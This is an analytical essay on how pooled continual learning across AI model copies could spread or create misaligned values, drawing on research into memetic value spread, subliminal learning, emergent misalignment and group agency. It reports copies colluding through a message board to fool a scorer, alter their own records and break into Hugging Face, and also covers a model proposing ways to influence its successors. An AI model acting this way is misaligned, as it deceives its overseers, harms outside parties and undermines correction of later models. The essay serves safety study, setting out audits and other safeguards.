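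Communication between copies seems more advanced. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Pathways AI's *Coasean Economics of Agent Swarms* reports that 1,200 agents worked together through a message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages. Many formed small hierarchies, but no single agent directed the whole group. Pathways AI thinks training agents in groups probably explains how well they coordinated, which would fit the step from Agent-2 to Agent-3.

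Copies that coordinate this well might also be able to agree on what grades to give each other's work. But the incident happened in a test, outside any update cycle, so it isn't evidence of an aim that lasts from one set of weights to the next.

A laboratory could measure the effect of handing choices over to the model one at a time. For example, copies of the current model could select the training records for one new checkpoint and an unrelated model could select those for another, with the same reward and release test for both. If a habit like the sundry entries grew stronger only in the first checkpoint, the model's own choice of data would be the likely cause.

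## How a rare value could spread through shared weights

Copies that choose the training records for the next checkpoint can strengthen a habit unintentionally. Alex Mallen's 2025 paper *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes copies that would try to do this on purpose. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread by imitation, as jokes and fashions do.

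### A value that recruits later copies

The argument breaks down into four premises:

1. In some situations, a few copies come to hold a value that concerns the long-term future.
2. The value gives those copies a reason to influence later copies, because later copies that share it will also act on it.
3. The copies have a channel for that influence, such as a memory that later copies read.
4. Most other values give a copy no such reason. A copy that cares only about finishing a tax return gains nothing from what next month's copies care about.

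If all four hold, the long-term value can become more common while the others don't, even if it starts out very rare. Mallen adds that many values of this kind are dangerous.

Copies with the same weights can hold different values because their contexts differ. The weights make a rare value possible, and a particular task or conversation brings it out in a few copies. If one copy in 1,000 holds the value, the shared weights produce it in about one situation in 1,000. The value spreads when later checkpoints produce it in more situations.

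Mallen's example is a model that, in some contexts, objects to how its developer handles AI welfare, meaning the interests that AI systems may have. Occasionally a copy writes a note about this in a shared memory so that later copies will care more. After many such notes, the concern might grow strong enough to motivate copies to take power over the company. Mallen grants that the concern might be justified. Tests before release could miss the problem because the model had hardly ever acted on the value by then.

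### Feedback from people and training on text

Mallen writes mostly about memory banks, but he also covers periodic training on recent code and conversations, which would put what the copies wrote into the weights. He makes an exception for training on human feedback, because people decide how strongly to reinforce each piece of behaviour, so there is no intended channel from one copy to the next. Copies could create one only if they were already acting with their training in mind, perhaps in coordination. Even then, it is unclear how well specific conclusions would carry over.

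The training formulas show the difference. If y is what a copy wrote in context x, training on text moves the weights in the direction

Σ ∇ log π_θ(y | x),

which makes everything in each record more likely. Training on feedback multiplies each term by a reward R. Suppose a bookkeeping copy adds a remark about AI welfare to a client's monthly report. If the client rates the accounts and ignores the remark, reports with and without it earn the same reward on average, so training gives the remark no consistent push. If clients find it odd, training suppresses it. But a checkpoint trained on the text of the report learns to write the remark too.

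Cursor's cycle depends on users' reactions, so Mallen's exception largely covers it. The batch distillation that Patel and Millidge have in mind would train the central model on what the copies wrote.

Training on the copies' writing can spread a rare value only if reports that express it are overrepresented in the training data, perhaps because copies with the value write more or because whoever selects the records prefers theirs. If the developer trains on a fair sample and the new checkpoint reproduces it faithfully, remarks expressing the value stay as common as before.

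### Whether deployment would favour such values

A commenter under Mallen's post doubts that power-seeking values would spread this way. Training before release already selects among a model's behaviours, and the commenter expects selection among written memories to be weaker and more benign. If the stronger selection in training didn't produce power-seeking values, the weaker selection in deployment is unlikely to. On this view, copies are more likely to pass on faults already seen in training, such as sloppy work and reward hacks.

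Long-term values are also at a disadvantage. If a memory survives because it helps a six-month project, each round of selection takes six months, and ideas that help sooner go through many more rounds. The commenter concedes that the argument weakens if the developer works hard to suppress such values in training and ignores them in deployment.

Someone replying in the same thread pointed out that a copy's work in a training exercise has almost no effect once the exercise ends, while a deployed copy works on projects that later copies will continue, so concern about what happens after the next update is more natural in deployment. The commenter agreed but still thought written memories could hardly give such values to a model with fixed weights. Pooled learning also changes the weights, so that reassurance doesn't apply.

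*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* extends Mallen's argument to copies that share weight updates. In the paper's scenario, learning on the job might first give the model an undesirable goal that appears only in certain contexts. Copies that reflect on conflicts between their goals might then settle on a broader goal that reaches beyond their current task, and pass it on to other copies through the shared updates. A dangerous value could therefore emerge even if the original training created only the conditions for it.

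The post also offers some evidence for the second premise. In the known cases of language models trying to influence other models' training data, the models seem to have been playing characters that valued their own survival or replication. Such characters have had to rely on people, for instance by persuading users to share the prompts that produce them. These cases fit the premise, but they don't show how often a copy doing ordinary work would develop such a value.

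### How fast a value could spread

If a share p of the copies holds the value, the odds of holding it are p/(1 − p). One copy in 1,000 corresponds to odds of 1 to 999. Suppose each update multiplies the odds by 1 + s. After n updates,

p_n / (1 − p_n) = (1 + s)^n · p_0 / (1 − p_0).

This rule holds if records from copies with the value are 1 + s times as likely to enter the training data as records from other copies, and the new checkpoint reproduces the resulting mixture. Training on ratings can follow the same rule. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, each update multiplies the odds by e^{β·gap} instead of 1 + s.

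With s = 0.1, half the copies hold the value after about 73 updates, because 1.1^73 is about 1,050, just enough to offset the initial odds of 999 to 1 against a copy holding it. The table shows how much the result depends on s when one copy in 1,000 holds the value at the start.

| s | Updates until half the copies hold the value | Time at five hours per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 695 | 145 days |
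| 0.1 | 73 | 15 days |
| 0.5 | 18 | 4 days |
| −0.1 | Never | – |

For most of those 15 days, the value would be easy to overlook. It takes about 24 updates to reach 1% of copies, another 25 to reach 10%, and another 23 to reach half. With s = −0.1, the value dies out, and only about one copy in two million would hold it after 73 updates. A developer that updated its model only once a month would take six years to make 73 updates.

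Nobody has measured s. Mallen, who had seen no clear example of the risk, calls the whole thing speculative. To estimate s, researchers could give one copy in 1,000 a harmless preference, run several update cycles, and count how many copies hold it afterwards. They would probably find that s varies. For example, a value might spread while it is rare, then become less common once users start complaining about it. A positive s also wouldn't prove that copies were promoting the value, since training can strengthen a tendency without any copy intending it.

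### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The remark about AI welfare is at least visible in the report. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from text that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their basic experiment, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated, goes as follows:

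1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. Software discards any answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists and ask for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues trained student models on lists of numbers written by a teacher model that had been instructed to prefer a particular animal. They trained control students on lists from a model without that instruction. The teacher's students often came to prefer its animal. A misaligned teacher could also pass on its misalignment through numbers, code or written reasoning.

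In the replication, each student trained on 10,000 lists. The effect was strong in the open model Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. It also varied by trait. Qwen students whose teachers had been told to love Donald Trump named him as their favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the controls. But some students named their teacher's favourite animal less often than the controls did. Lists of chess moves transmitted the traits less strongly than lists of numbers.

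For one of the animals, the panda, van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's lists from the control lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who checked the lists before training would have had little reason to reject them.

This experiment closely resembles pooled learning. The teacher and student began with identical weights, and the teacher loved owls only because of an instruction in its context. Deployed copies also share the same weights and differ only in their contexts. If something in one copy's context led it to hold a value, its ordinary work could carry traces of that value, and training on that work could move the value into the shared weights.

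### Why a common starting point matters

A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows how training on number answers could pass on a preference for owls. The network answers number prompts with a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Both weights start at 0. A teacher trained to prefer owls has b = 1, so it answers number prompts with 1. A student starts from the original weights and trains only to give that answer. Since a and b affect the answer equally, training raises both to 0.5, and the student ends up with half the teacher's preference for owls. In a differently wired network, b might have no effect on number answers, and the same training would then leave the student's preference for owls unchanged.

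Larger networks behave similarly under suitable conditions. Let Δ be a small change in the teacher's weights, and let J record how much each weight affects the outputs. If the student starts from the old weights and trains to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its first step is η·JᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap of this step with Δ is

η · ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. So the step doesn't take the student away from the teacher's change, and usually takes it closer, even if the prompts have nothing to do with what the teacher learned.

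Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different origins. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that such transfer is impossible because both networks need the same internal links between a bias and its side effects on other outputs. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found exceptions. They trained thousands of students based on small open models with 160 million weights. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among these was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

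Transfer therefore does not strictly require a common origin, but a common origin made transfer through numbers far stronger. When students instead wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

Tang and colleagues also found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up develop separately during a model's original training. Some checkpoints passed on preferences well but picked them up poorly. If that holds for deployed models, a developer who finds that the current checkpoint resists a trait can't assume that later ones will.

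### How far the effect reaches

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. It depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on context. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when given the same instructions as in training, and in 12.9% without instructions. Without training, the rate was 8.9%.

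Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so transfer doesn't require adapters. Its dependence on context may protect a deployed model better, because customers give their copies different instructions. But all chats share some formatting, and Nief and colleagues found that the effect could come to depend on that formatting when there were no instructions.

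Pooling would also dilute a trait from a rare copy. In the basic experiments, one teacher wrote all the student's data. In a pool where one copy in 1,000 holds a value, the other 999 supply most of the text, and training on their records moves the weights towards the usual behaviour. The growth calculation doesn't capture this well, since it assumes that the new checkpoint reproduces even rare traits in proportion.

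An odd taste in animals would be harmless, but more complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) set up a chess game that a model could win only by cheating. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that almost always cheated went on to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students had seen no names or French in their training data, but they answered in French to an average of 23.5% of prompts containing a woman's name, and never to other prompts. That result is relevant to Mallen's first premise, because a value that appears only in certain situations is also a conditional behaviour.

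No student matched its teacher, and most of these results relied on training with the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number. When a student learned the French rule from the numbers alone, it needed 50 times as much data and reached 17% at best. Qwen's skill at counting letters did not transfer to a model with a different origin.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Subliminal learning could carry a value from copy to copy, but something has to produce the value first. One possible source is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues described in 2025. They trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models became misaligned on unrelated questions too. Such models can endorse extremist politics, misogyny or AI rule over people.

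Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, reproduced the effect in models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained each model on bad answers to 4,100 prompts from one combination, and another language model judged its behaviour on the other combinations. An answer counted only if it was misaligned and coherent, so nonsense didn't inflate the results.

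The misbehaviour spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring would be more likely to give harmful tutoring in finance than harmful summaries of medical texts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

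In pooled learning, the bad examples could come from work the copies do for customers. If some copies learned to give self-serving financial advice because it earned commissions, training on their work could affect other copies' medical advice. A developer who tested only the finance copies would miss the effect on medical advice.

Askin and colleagues also tested a form of training that affects Mallen's exception for feedback. The student wrote its own answers, and a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each word. The student became more misaligned than students trained on text the teacher had written. If the developer has copies score other copies' work word by word like this, the scores can carry a value that the text doesn't. A single grade for a whole answer would carry much less information. Mallen's exception therefore works best when the feedback comes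 from people.

### Limiting the spread

The safeguards Mallen suggests take advantage of the model not being badly misaligned at the start. He recommends repeating safety audits throughout deployment, because no test before release can reproduce months of accumulated changes. Suppose auditors examine 300 conversations at a time. When one copy in 1,000 holds the value, they have a 26% chance of seeing it. After 24 updates with s = 0.1, the chance is about 95%, and 99% of copies are still unaffected. These chances hold only if the auditors recognise the value and test situations that bring it out. Audits also take a lot of staff time, and Mallen notes that the audit team may already be busy with the next model.

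Dividing the copies into separate pools would keep a value that arose in only one pool from spreading to the others. The developer could also compare the pools, and a tendency that grew in only one of ten would stand out. If the starting checkpoint already had the tendency, however, it might grow in all ten. Smaller pools also learn less, because each is less likely to encounter a rare situation. Merging the pools to share what they learned would again give the value a way to spread, as happens when an unsafe model is merged with others.

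Checking the text before training offers less protection than it seems to, because subliminal learning can work through text that looks harmless. Looking inside the network may help if the developer already knows which trait to look for. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced transferred traits to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the training data eliminated nearly all of the effect. But Dubiński and colleagues found that a single direction could not fully reproduce the skills their student models had acquired, so this method may miss some of what is transferred.

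The developer can also add examples of good behaviour to each update. Askin and colleagues found that training on good answers from almost any one of their combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. In the growth calculation with s = 0.1, the value would become rarer if the extra training cut its odds by more than about 9% per update.

If a value has already spread, the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint. Retraining on the saved records could then recover the lost lessons, but it could also bring the value back, because a growing share of those records comes from copies that held it. To avoid this, the developer needs to know which checkpoint produced each record and leave out those from after the value began to spread.

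## Whether the merged model could have goals of its own

Mallen's argument starts with copies that already hold a long-term value and try to spread it. A merged model might also end up with a goal that no copy held, because of how training combines what the copies learned. Averaging can bring out tendencies too faint to notice in any one copy, harmless habits from different copies can combine, and a model can change the data that trains its successor. Whether any of these effects produces a goal depends on how "goal" is defined.

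### What a cross-update goal would look like

A developer would have good reason to speak of a cross-update goal if it observed all of the following:

- Copies favour the same outcome in tasks that have little else in common.
- When circumstances block one way of reaching the outcome, copies find another.
- Copies act now to affect what later checkpoints do, even when their own task gains nothing from it.

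The habit of filing doubtful items under "sundry expenses" would fail the first condition if it appeared only in bookkeeping. It would look more like a goal if copies that write training manuals or design accounting software also steered people towards a catch-all account. To check the second condition, the developer could close the sundry account and see whether a copy picks the next account on the list, as it might out of habit, or opens a new catch-all account under another name, as it might if it had a goal.

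The third condition is close to what Joe Carlsmith calls a beyond-episode goal in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). An episode is roughly the stretch of work that training scores. Carlsmith lists such goals among the prerequisites for a model to game its training to gain power. Another is situational awareness, which is the model's knowledge of what it is and how people train it. A copy can't act for the sake of later checkpoints unless it has some idea that they will exist and that its work may shape them. But not every beyond-episode goal is about checkpoints. For example, a copy could want a client to be solvent in five years without caring what later versions of the model are like.

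The developer could test the third condition with two groups of 1,000 copies, all running the same weights and doing the same job. Each copy may leave a note when it finishes. The developer tells one group that their notes will help train the next checkpoint, and tells the other that their notes will be deleted unread. If 3% of the notes in both groups recommend the sundry account, recommending it is probably just a habit. If the figure is 12% in the first group and 3% in the second, the copies are responding to the chance to influence their successor.

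The copies might still only be trying to write helpful training material. The developer would have to test whether they continued the habit after learning that it was unwanted, and whether the next checkpoint did the same. Copies that recognised the test might hide the effect.

### Tendencies that show up only in the average

Suppose each copy's work produces a proposed change to the weights. Each change combines a push of 0.2 towards recommending that a project be extended with random variation, typically of size 1, from the events of that copy's job. A single copy's change then points towards extending projects only 58% of the time, so a developer who inspected it would find almost no sign of the push.

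Averaging n independent changes leaves the common part at 0.2 but shrinks the random part to 1/√n. The ratio between them is

0.2 / (1/√n) = 0.2 · √n.

| Copies averaged | Common part | Typical random part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.032 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 |

With 1,000 copies, the common part of their updates is 6.3 times the noise. Averaging leaves the common part the same size but removes most of the noise, and each further update cycle can add another 0.2 to the common part. The approval of ChatGPT's users could build up into a tendency to flatter in much the same way.

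The calculation assumes that the copies' random variations are independent. If 1% of the variance is common to all copies, perhaps because they all read the same news that week, the ratio with 1,000 copies falls to 1.9, and no number of copies can raise it above 2. The lower ratio gives the developer little reassurance, because the shared variation also enters the merged model's weights.

Averaging strengthens the model's disposition to recommend extensions but doesn't add any aim that those recommendations serve. The model might recommend an extension even when asking for one would get the project cancelled.

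The merged model would have a goal only if what the copies learned in common concerned an outcome, such as the project's survival, and the model planned for that outcome. Large language models can already plan towards outcomes that users set. If many copies were inclined to plan for their projects' survival, but too weakly for anyone to notice in a single copy, averaging could produce an inclination that affects them all. The merged model would then have a goal that no copy had shown. That goal would still be limited to each task, unless the copies also cared what later checkpoints did.

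### Harmless habits that combine

Training can also combine habits that different copies learned separately. Suppose some bookkeeping copies learned to leave notes for whoever does next month's accounts, others learned to follow any notes they find, and others learned to postpone an unclear item instead of guessing. Each habit is sensible on its own. But a copy with all three leaves a note saying the unclear item should wait, next month's copy follows the note and renews it, and nobody ever resolves the item. This behavior looks like a plan to hide something, carried on across several checkpoints.

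Testing the specialists separately would not reveal the problem, because none of them has all three habits. Testing every combination of habits soon becomes impractical, since 40 habits form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) makes a similar point about groups of AI agents, which may lack safety properties that every member has. It cites a result that a group may not accept correction even if each of its agents does.

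Something like this happened in training at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, copies sometimes wrote notes into shared systems, often as a memory aid or to test how a system worked. Other copies found the notes, inferred that other copies were there, and began exchanging information in the same place. OpenAI believes this grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other copies helped. It had also trained persistence into the research model that led the break-in. Note-taking, teamwork and persistence are all useful in an assistant, but together they made it more likely that copies meant to work alone would find each other and cheat.

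A chain of habits is still only a disposition as long as each step needs its own trigger. If the bookkeepers' developer bans notes, the chain breaks, because none of the three habits includes finding another way to pass on the message. To have a goal, the model would need something that keeps it working toward the same outcome when the steps have to change.

Persistence comes closest to giving the merged model a goal of its own, because a persistent copy tries another method when its first one fails. Developers want this within a task, but it is worrying when the copy pursues an outcome that extends beyond the task, such as keeping a doubtful item out of the accounts permanently.

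### Models that change their own training data

A deployed model influences the people it serves, and their reactions become its next training data. Suppose an assistant has equal numbers of demanding and easy-going users, and satisfies 60% of the demanding ones and 90% of the easy-going ones. Its overall satisfaction rate is 75%. If it annoys half of the demanding users into leaving, the rate rises to 80%, although the assistant has not improved.

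In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when training leads a system to exploit such an opening. They call the incentive to do so *hidden* if the system wouldn't learn to act on it, no matter how long it trained. Ordinary training often hides the incentive by scoring each action only on its immediate result. To see what might reveal it, they built a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows the learner's reward in each round.

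| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round and 1 less in the next. The training counted only the reward from the current round, and learners almost always came to defect, as intended.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop. They trained several learners in parallel and regularly replaced the weights of the worst-scoring fifth with those of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. A learner that has just cooperated starts the next round with an advantage, so it tends to score well when the loop compares learners and to be copied. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons both made cooperation more common. One other method, with no outer loop, also kept cooperating in three of five runs. It mostly repeated its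 own moves, so cooperating coincided with good rewards.

This result complicates the third condition for a cross-update goal. The cooperating learners gave up immediate reward for the sake of later rounds, yet each consisted only of a number that set its chance of defecting, which can't represent a future round or a plan. Selection alone produced behaviour that looks far-sighted, so a developer should also check whether copies change their means.

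Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations gradually changed what its readers liked and who kept reading. The outer loop made the recommenders more accurate but made readers' interests drift faster and further. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader. The drift was built into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the outer loop can make it worse. This happened only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

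Pooled learning can contain an outer loop too. Cursor's five-hour updates are based on scores for individual sessions, much like ordinary training in the game. But if a developer ran several checkpoints for a month each and built on whichever had the most satisfied users, the developer might well choose the one that had driven demanding users away. Krueger and colleagues suggest rotating learners among environments, so that each one inherits the effects of another's behaviour. Here, the developer would swap the checkpoints' users before comparing them. Rotation mostly worked in their simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

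### Learning from the effects of earlier predictions

Repeated training alone can create a feedback loop, without any selection among checkpoints. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed what happens when a prediction affects the thing it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They describe retraining as

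θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z ∼ D(θ_t)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ],

where D(θ_t) is the data that results from deploying the current model and ℓ is the prediction error. Each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous one produced.

In a simplified version of their example, the model predicts that an event has probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ. The term μ comes from the world and doesn't depend on the prediction, while ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the event. Each round of retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. If μ = 0.1, ε = 0.3 and θ starts at zero, the first three rounds give 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139, and θ settles at μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143. The model then predicts a probability of about 64.3%, which matches how often the event happens.

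However, the error is smallest at a different value, μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.25. A model with that value predicts 75% and the event happens only 67.5% of the time, but the exaggerated prediction moves the event's probability further from 50%, and the average squared error falls from 0.230 to 0.225. Retraining doesn't reach this point because each round fits the current data and doesn't account for how the new model will change the next round's data.

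Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call the two processes learning and steering. In the example, retraining that settles at 0.143 is learning, although the model has influenced the world it learns about. A system that moved to 0.25 would be steering that world. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods designed to find a settled point end up at the largest error, so settling is different from pursuing accuracy.

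Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data and the error curve is smooth and bowl-shaped. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to a broad class of methods that learn from data as it arrives. A large language model's error curve isn't bowl-shaped, so a pooled model might drift for a long time without settling.

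Language models already influence their successors through text. Some assistants from other companies have claimed to be ChatGPT, probably because models now learn from text that includes its answers. This can happen without ChatGPT wanting to spread its name. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* suggests that developers can correct a narrow habit like this fairly easily with examples of the opposite behaviour, but that abstract attitudes and goals will probably be harder to change from one generation of models to the next.

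A data loop would involve a goal if the copies took into account how their work affected later training, and tried other ways to produce that effect when the developer blocked the first one. The developer could look for this by excluding some copies' work from the training data and telling those copies about it. A self-reinforcing habit would still appear in their work, at least until training changed the weights.

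### How a vote differs from an average

A merged model draws on many contributors, so it can be compared to a group of people. People often say that companies and committees want things, and Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that this can be literally true. On their account, an agent has beliefs about how things are, preferences about how they should be, and the ability to act on both. They argue that a group can have all three, and that its views can differ from those of most of its members.

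A committee of three might agree to release a checkpoint if it is more useful than the old one and safe enough.

| Member | More useful? | Safe enough? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, it releases the checkpoint, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. If it votes on all three questions, it contradicts itself. List and Pettit proved that no procedure that treats all members and all questions alike can give complete and consistent answers for every set of consistent opinions the members might hold. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.

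Averaging weights can also produce a model that recommends something most members don't. Suppose each member is a tiny network with one weight for usefulness and one for safety, and it recommends release if their product is above 0.4. Ana's weights are (1, 1), Ben's (1, 0) and Chloe's (0, 1), so only Ana's network recommends release. The averaged network has weights (2/3, 2/3), whose product is about 0.44, so it recommends release too.

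But averaging, unlike voting, takes into account how strong each contribution is. If Ben's safety weight is −1 instead of 0, his votes stay the same, but the average safety weight falls to 1/3, the product falls to 0.22, and the merged network rejects the checkpoint.

The committee's members vote on statements they understand, so they can also notice a contradiction and reconsider. A large network usually has no single weight that stands for "safe enough", and averaging the weights doesn't check whether the result makes sense. A member who disagrees with the committee's decision can argue his case again at the next meeting, but merging replaces every copy's weights with the average, so no copy keeps a dissenting view.

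Each copy of the merged model may well count as an agent within its own task. On List and Pettit's account, a thousand copies doing unrelated jobs don't form one agent just because they share weights. Something would also have to bring their views and actions together while they work.

### Which thing is the individual

Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* (2025) argues that there may be no single answer to whether copies of a model form one agent. It compares the copies to Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks growing from one root system. Each trunk is in a way an individual, because someone can fell it and leave the rest standing, but the whole grove is in a way an individual too.

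Kulveit lists several things that people might mean by one AI:

- a single conversation;
- all copies running on the same weights;
- a family of models that keeps its name and character through updates;
- a character that developers could recreate in a different network;
- a loose collective of similar AI systems.

A pooled learner fits the third description best, since its weights change with every cycle but people still treat it as the same assistant. It is therefore a persistent learner, but we can infer little about its goals from that. Kulveit recommends asking whether a conclusion about safety still holds under each of these meanings. Treating a model like a person can make its aims look more stable than they are. It can also hide cooperation between copies, which may act alike simply because each expects the others to do what it would do.

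The essay also reports that Kulveit asked Claude Opus what it could do if a militaristic successor were going to replace it. Claude's suggestions included influencing the systems that came after it, though it doubted that it could carry them out. A copy can evidently describe a plan to influence later checkpoints when asked, but this is weak evidence that copies would follow such a plan unprompted.

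One reader replied that the list leaves out systems built from several models, which pass work along and leave instructions for later conversations. The parts can have different weights and characters, so these systems fit none of Kulveit's categories and look more like an organisation. The reader also noted that these systems coordinate openly, while the essay mostly concerns copies that coordinate without talking. This seems right, and it matters for joint goals because a copy can get a goal from a note even if nothing in its weights gives it that goal. Deciding what counts as an individual is a practical problem for the law because, as *How to Count AIs* points out, a court must know which AI caused a harm before it can hold anyone responsible.

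### The break-in at Hugging Face

Copies pursued a joint aim of this kind in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of copies on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to attack a program through one particular flaw. Each copy was supposed to work alone. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and many of those may be impossible. Copies that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages in a store of software packages.

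In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe how more than 50 copies joined the message board within hours, and about 1,200 in the end. The copies' common aim was to make the automatic scorer pass them on tasks they couldn't solve. They split the work into projects, and one copy gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

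Some copies ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for copies with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. The break-in grew out of this work, mainly as a way to learn how the scorer functioned. About 700 copies took part. Of the 533 on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90% quickly joined. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical.

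The group clearly changed its methods when circumstances changed. It worked on replacing the target programs, altering the records of its own work and tampering with the scorer, and turned to Hugging Face when it found a way in. It also favoured one outcome across many tasks, although all of them belonged to the same test. But there is no evidence that it acted for the sake of later checkpoints. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the copies that altered their records did so to fool the scorer, not to influence training. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read the records, and they acknowledge that it made mistakes and might have misled them.

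Presumably, no weight update passed lessons between the copies during the test. The copies didn't all have the same weights, since about 95% ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their joint aim existed in the messages and in their contexts. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including all the main coordinators' runs, and the attack had revealed little about the scorer. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply.

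However, earlier training had already reinforced improvised communication. OpenAI found that in one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as copies sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose steeply. The weights seem to have made copies ready to find and work with each other, and the message board gave them something to work on.

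Anderson calls such goals context-dependent. He argues that they can still be dangerous, because a situation that brings out a goal in one copy is likely to bring it out in many others at the same time. He leaves open whether the group made each copy behave worse or was itself an agent with worse aims than its members. Retraining the copies might fix the problem in the first case, but in the second the developer may need to cut the channel between them.

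Anderson also expects groups like this to become more ambitious, because a copy with a larger aim has more reason to recruit help. The July group gives mixed support for this, since it kept to the modest aim of passing a test. He thinks accounts of the incident will almost certainly enter future training data and could make later models more inclined to form such groups, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

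On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. If it had instead trained a new checkpoint on these runs by scoring each copy on its own task, it would have discouraged sacrifices for the group, because the copies that made them usually failed their own tasks. Training on the message board's text would have taught the next checkpoint to make such sacrifices.
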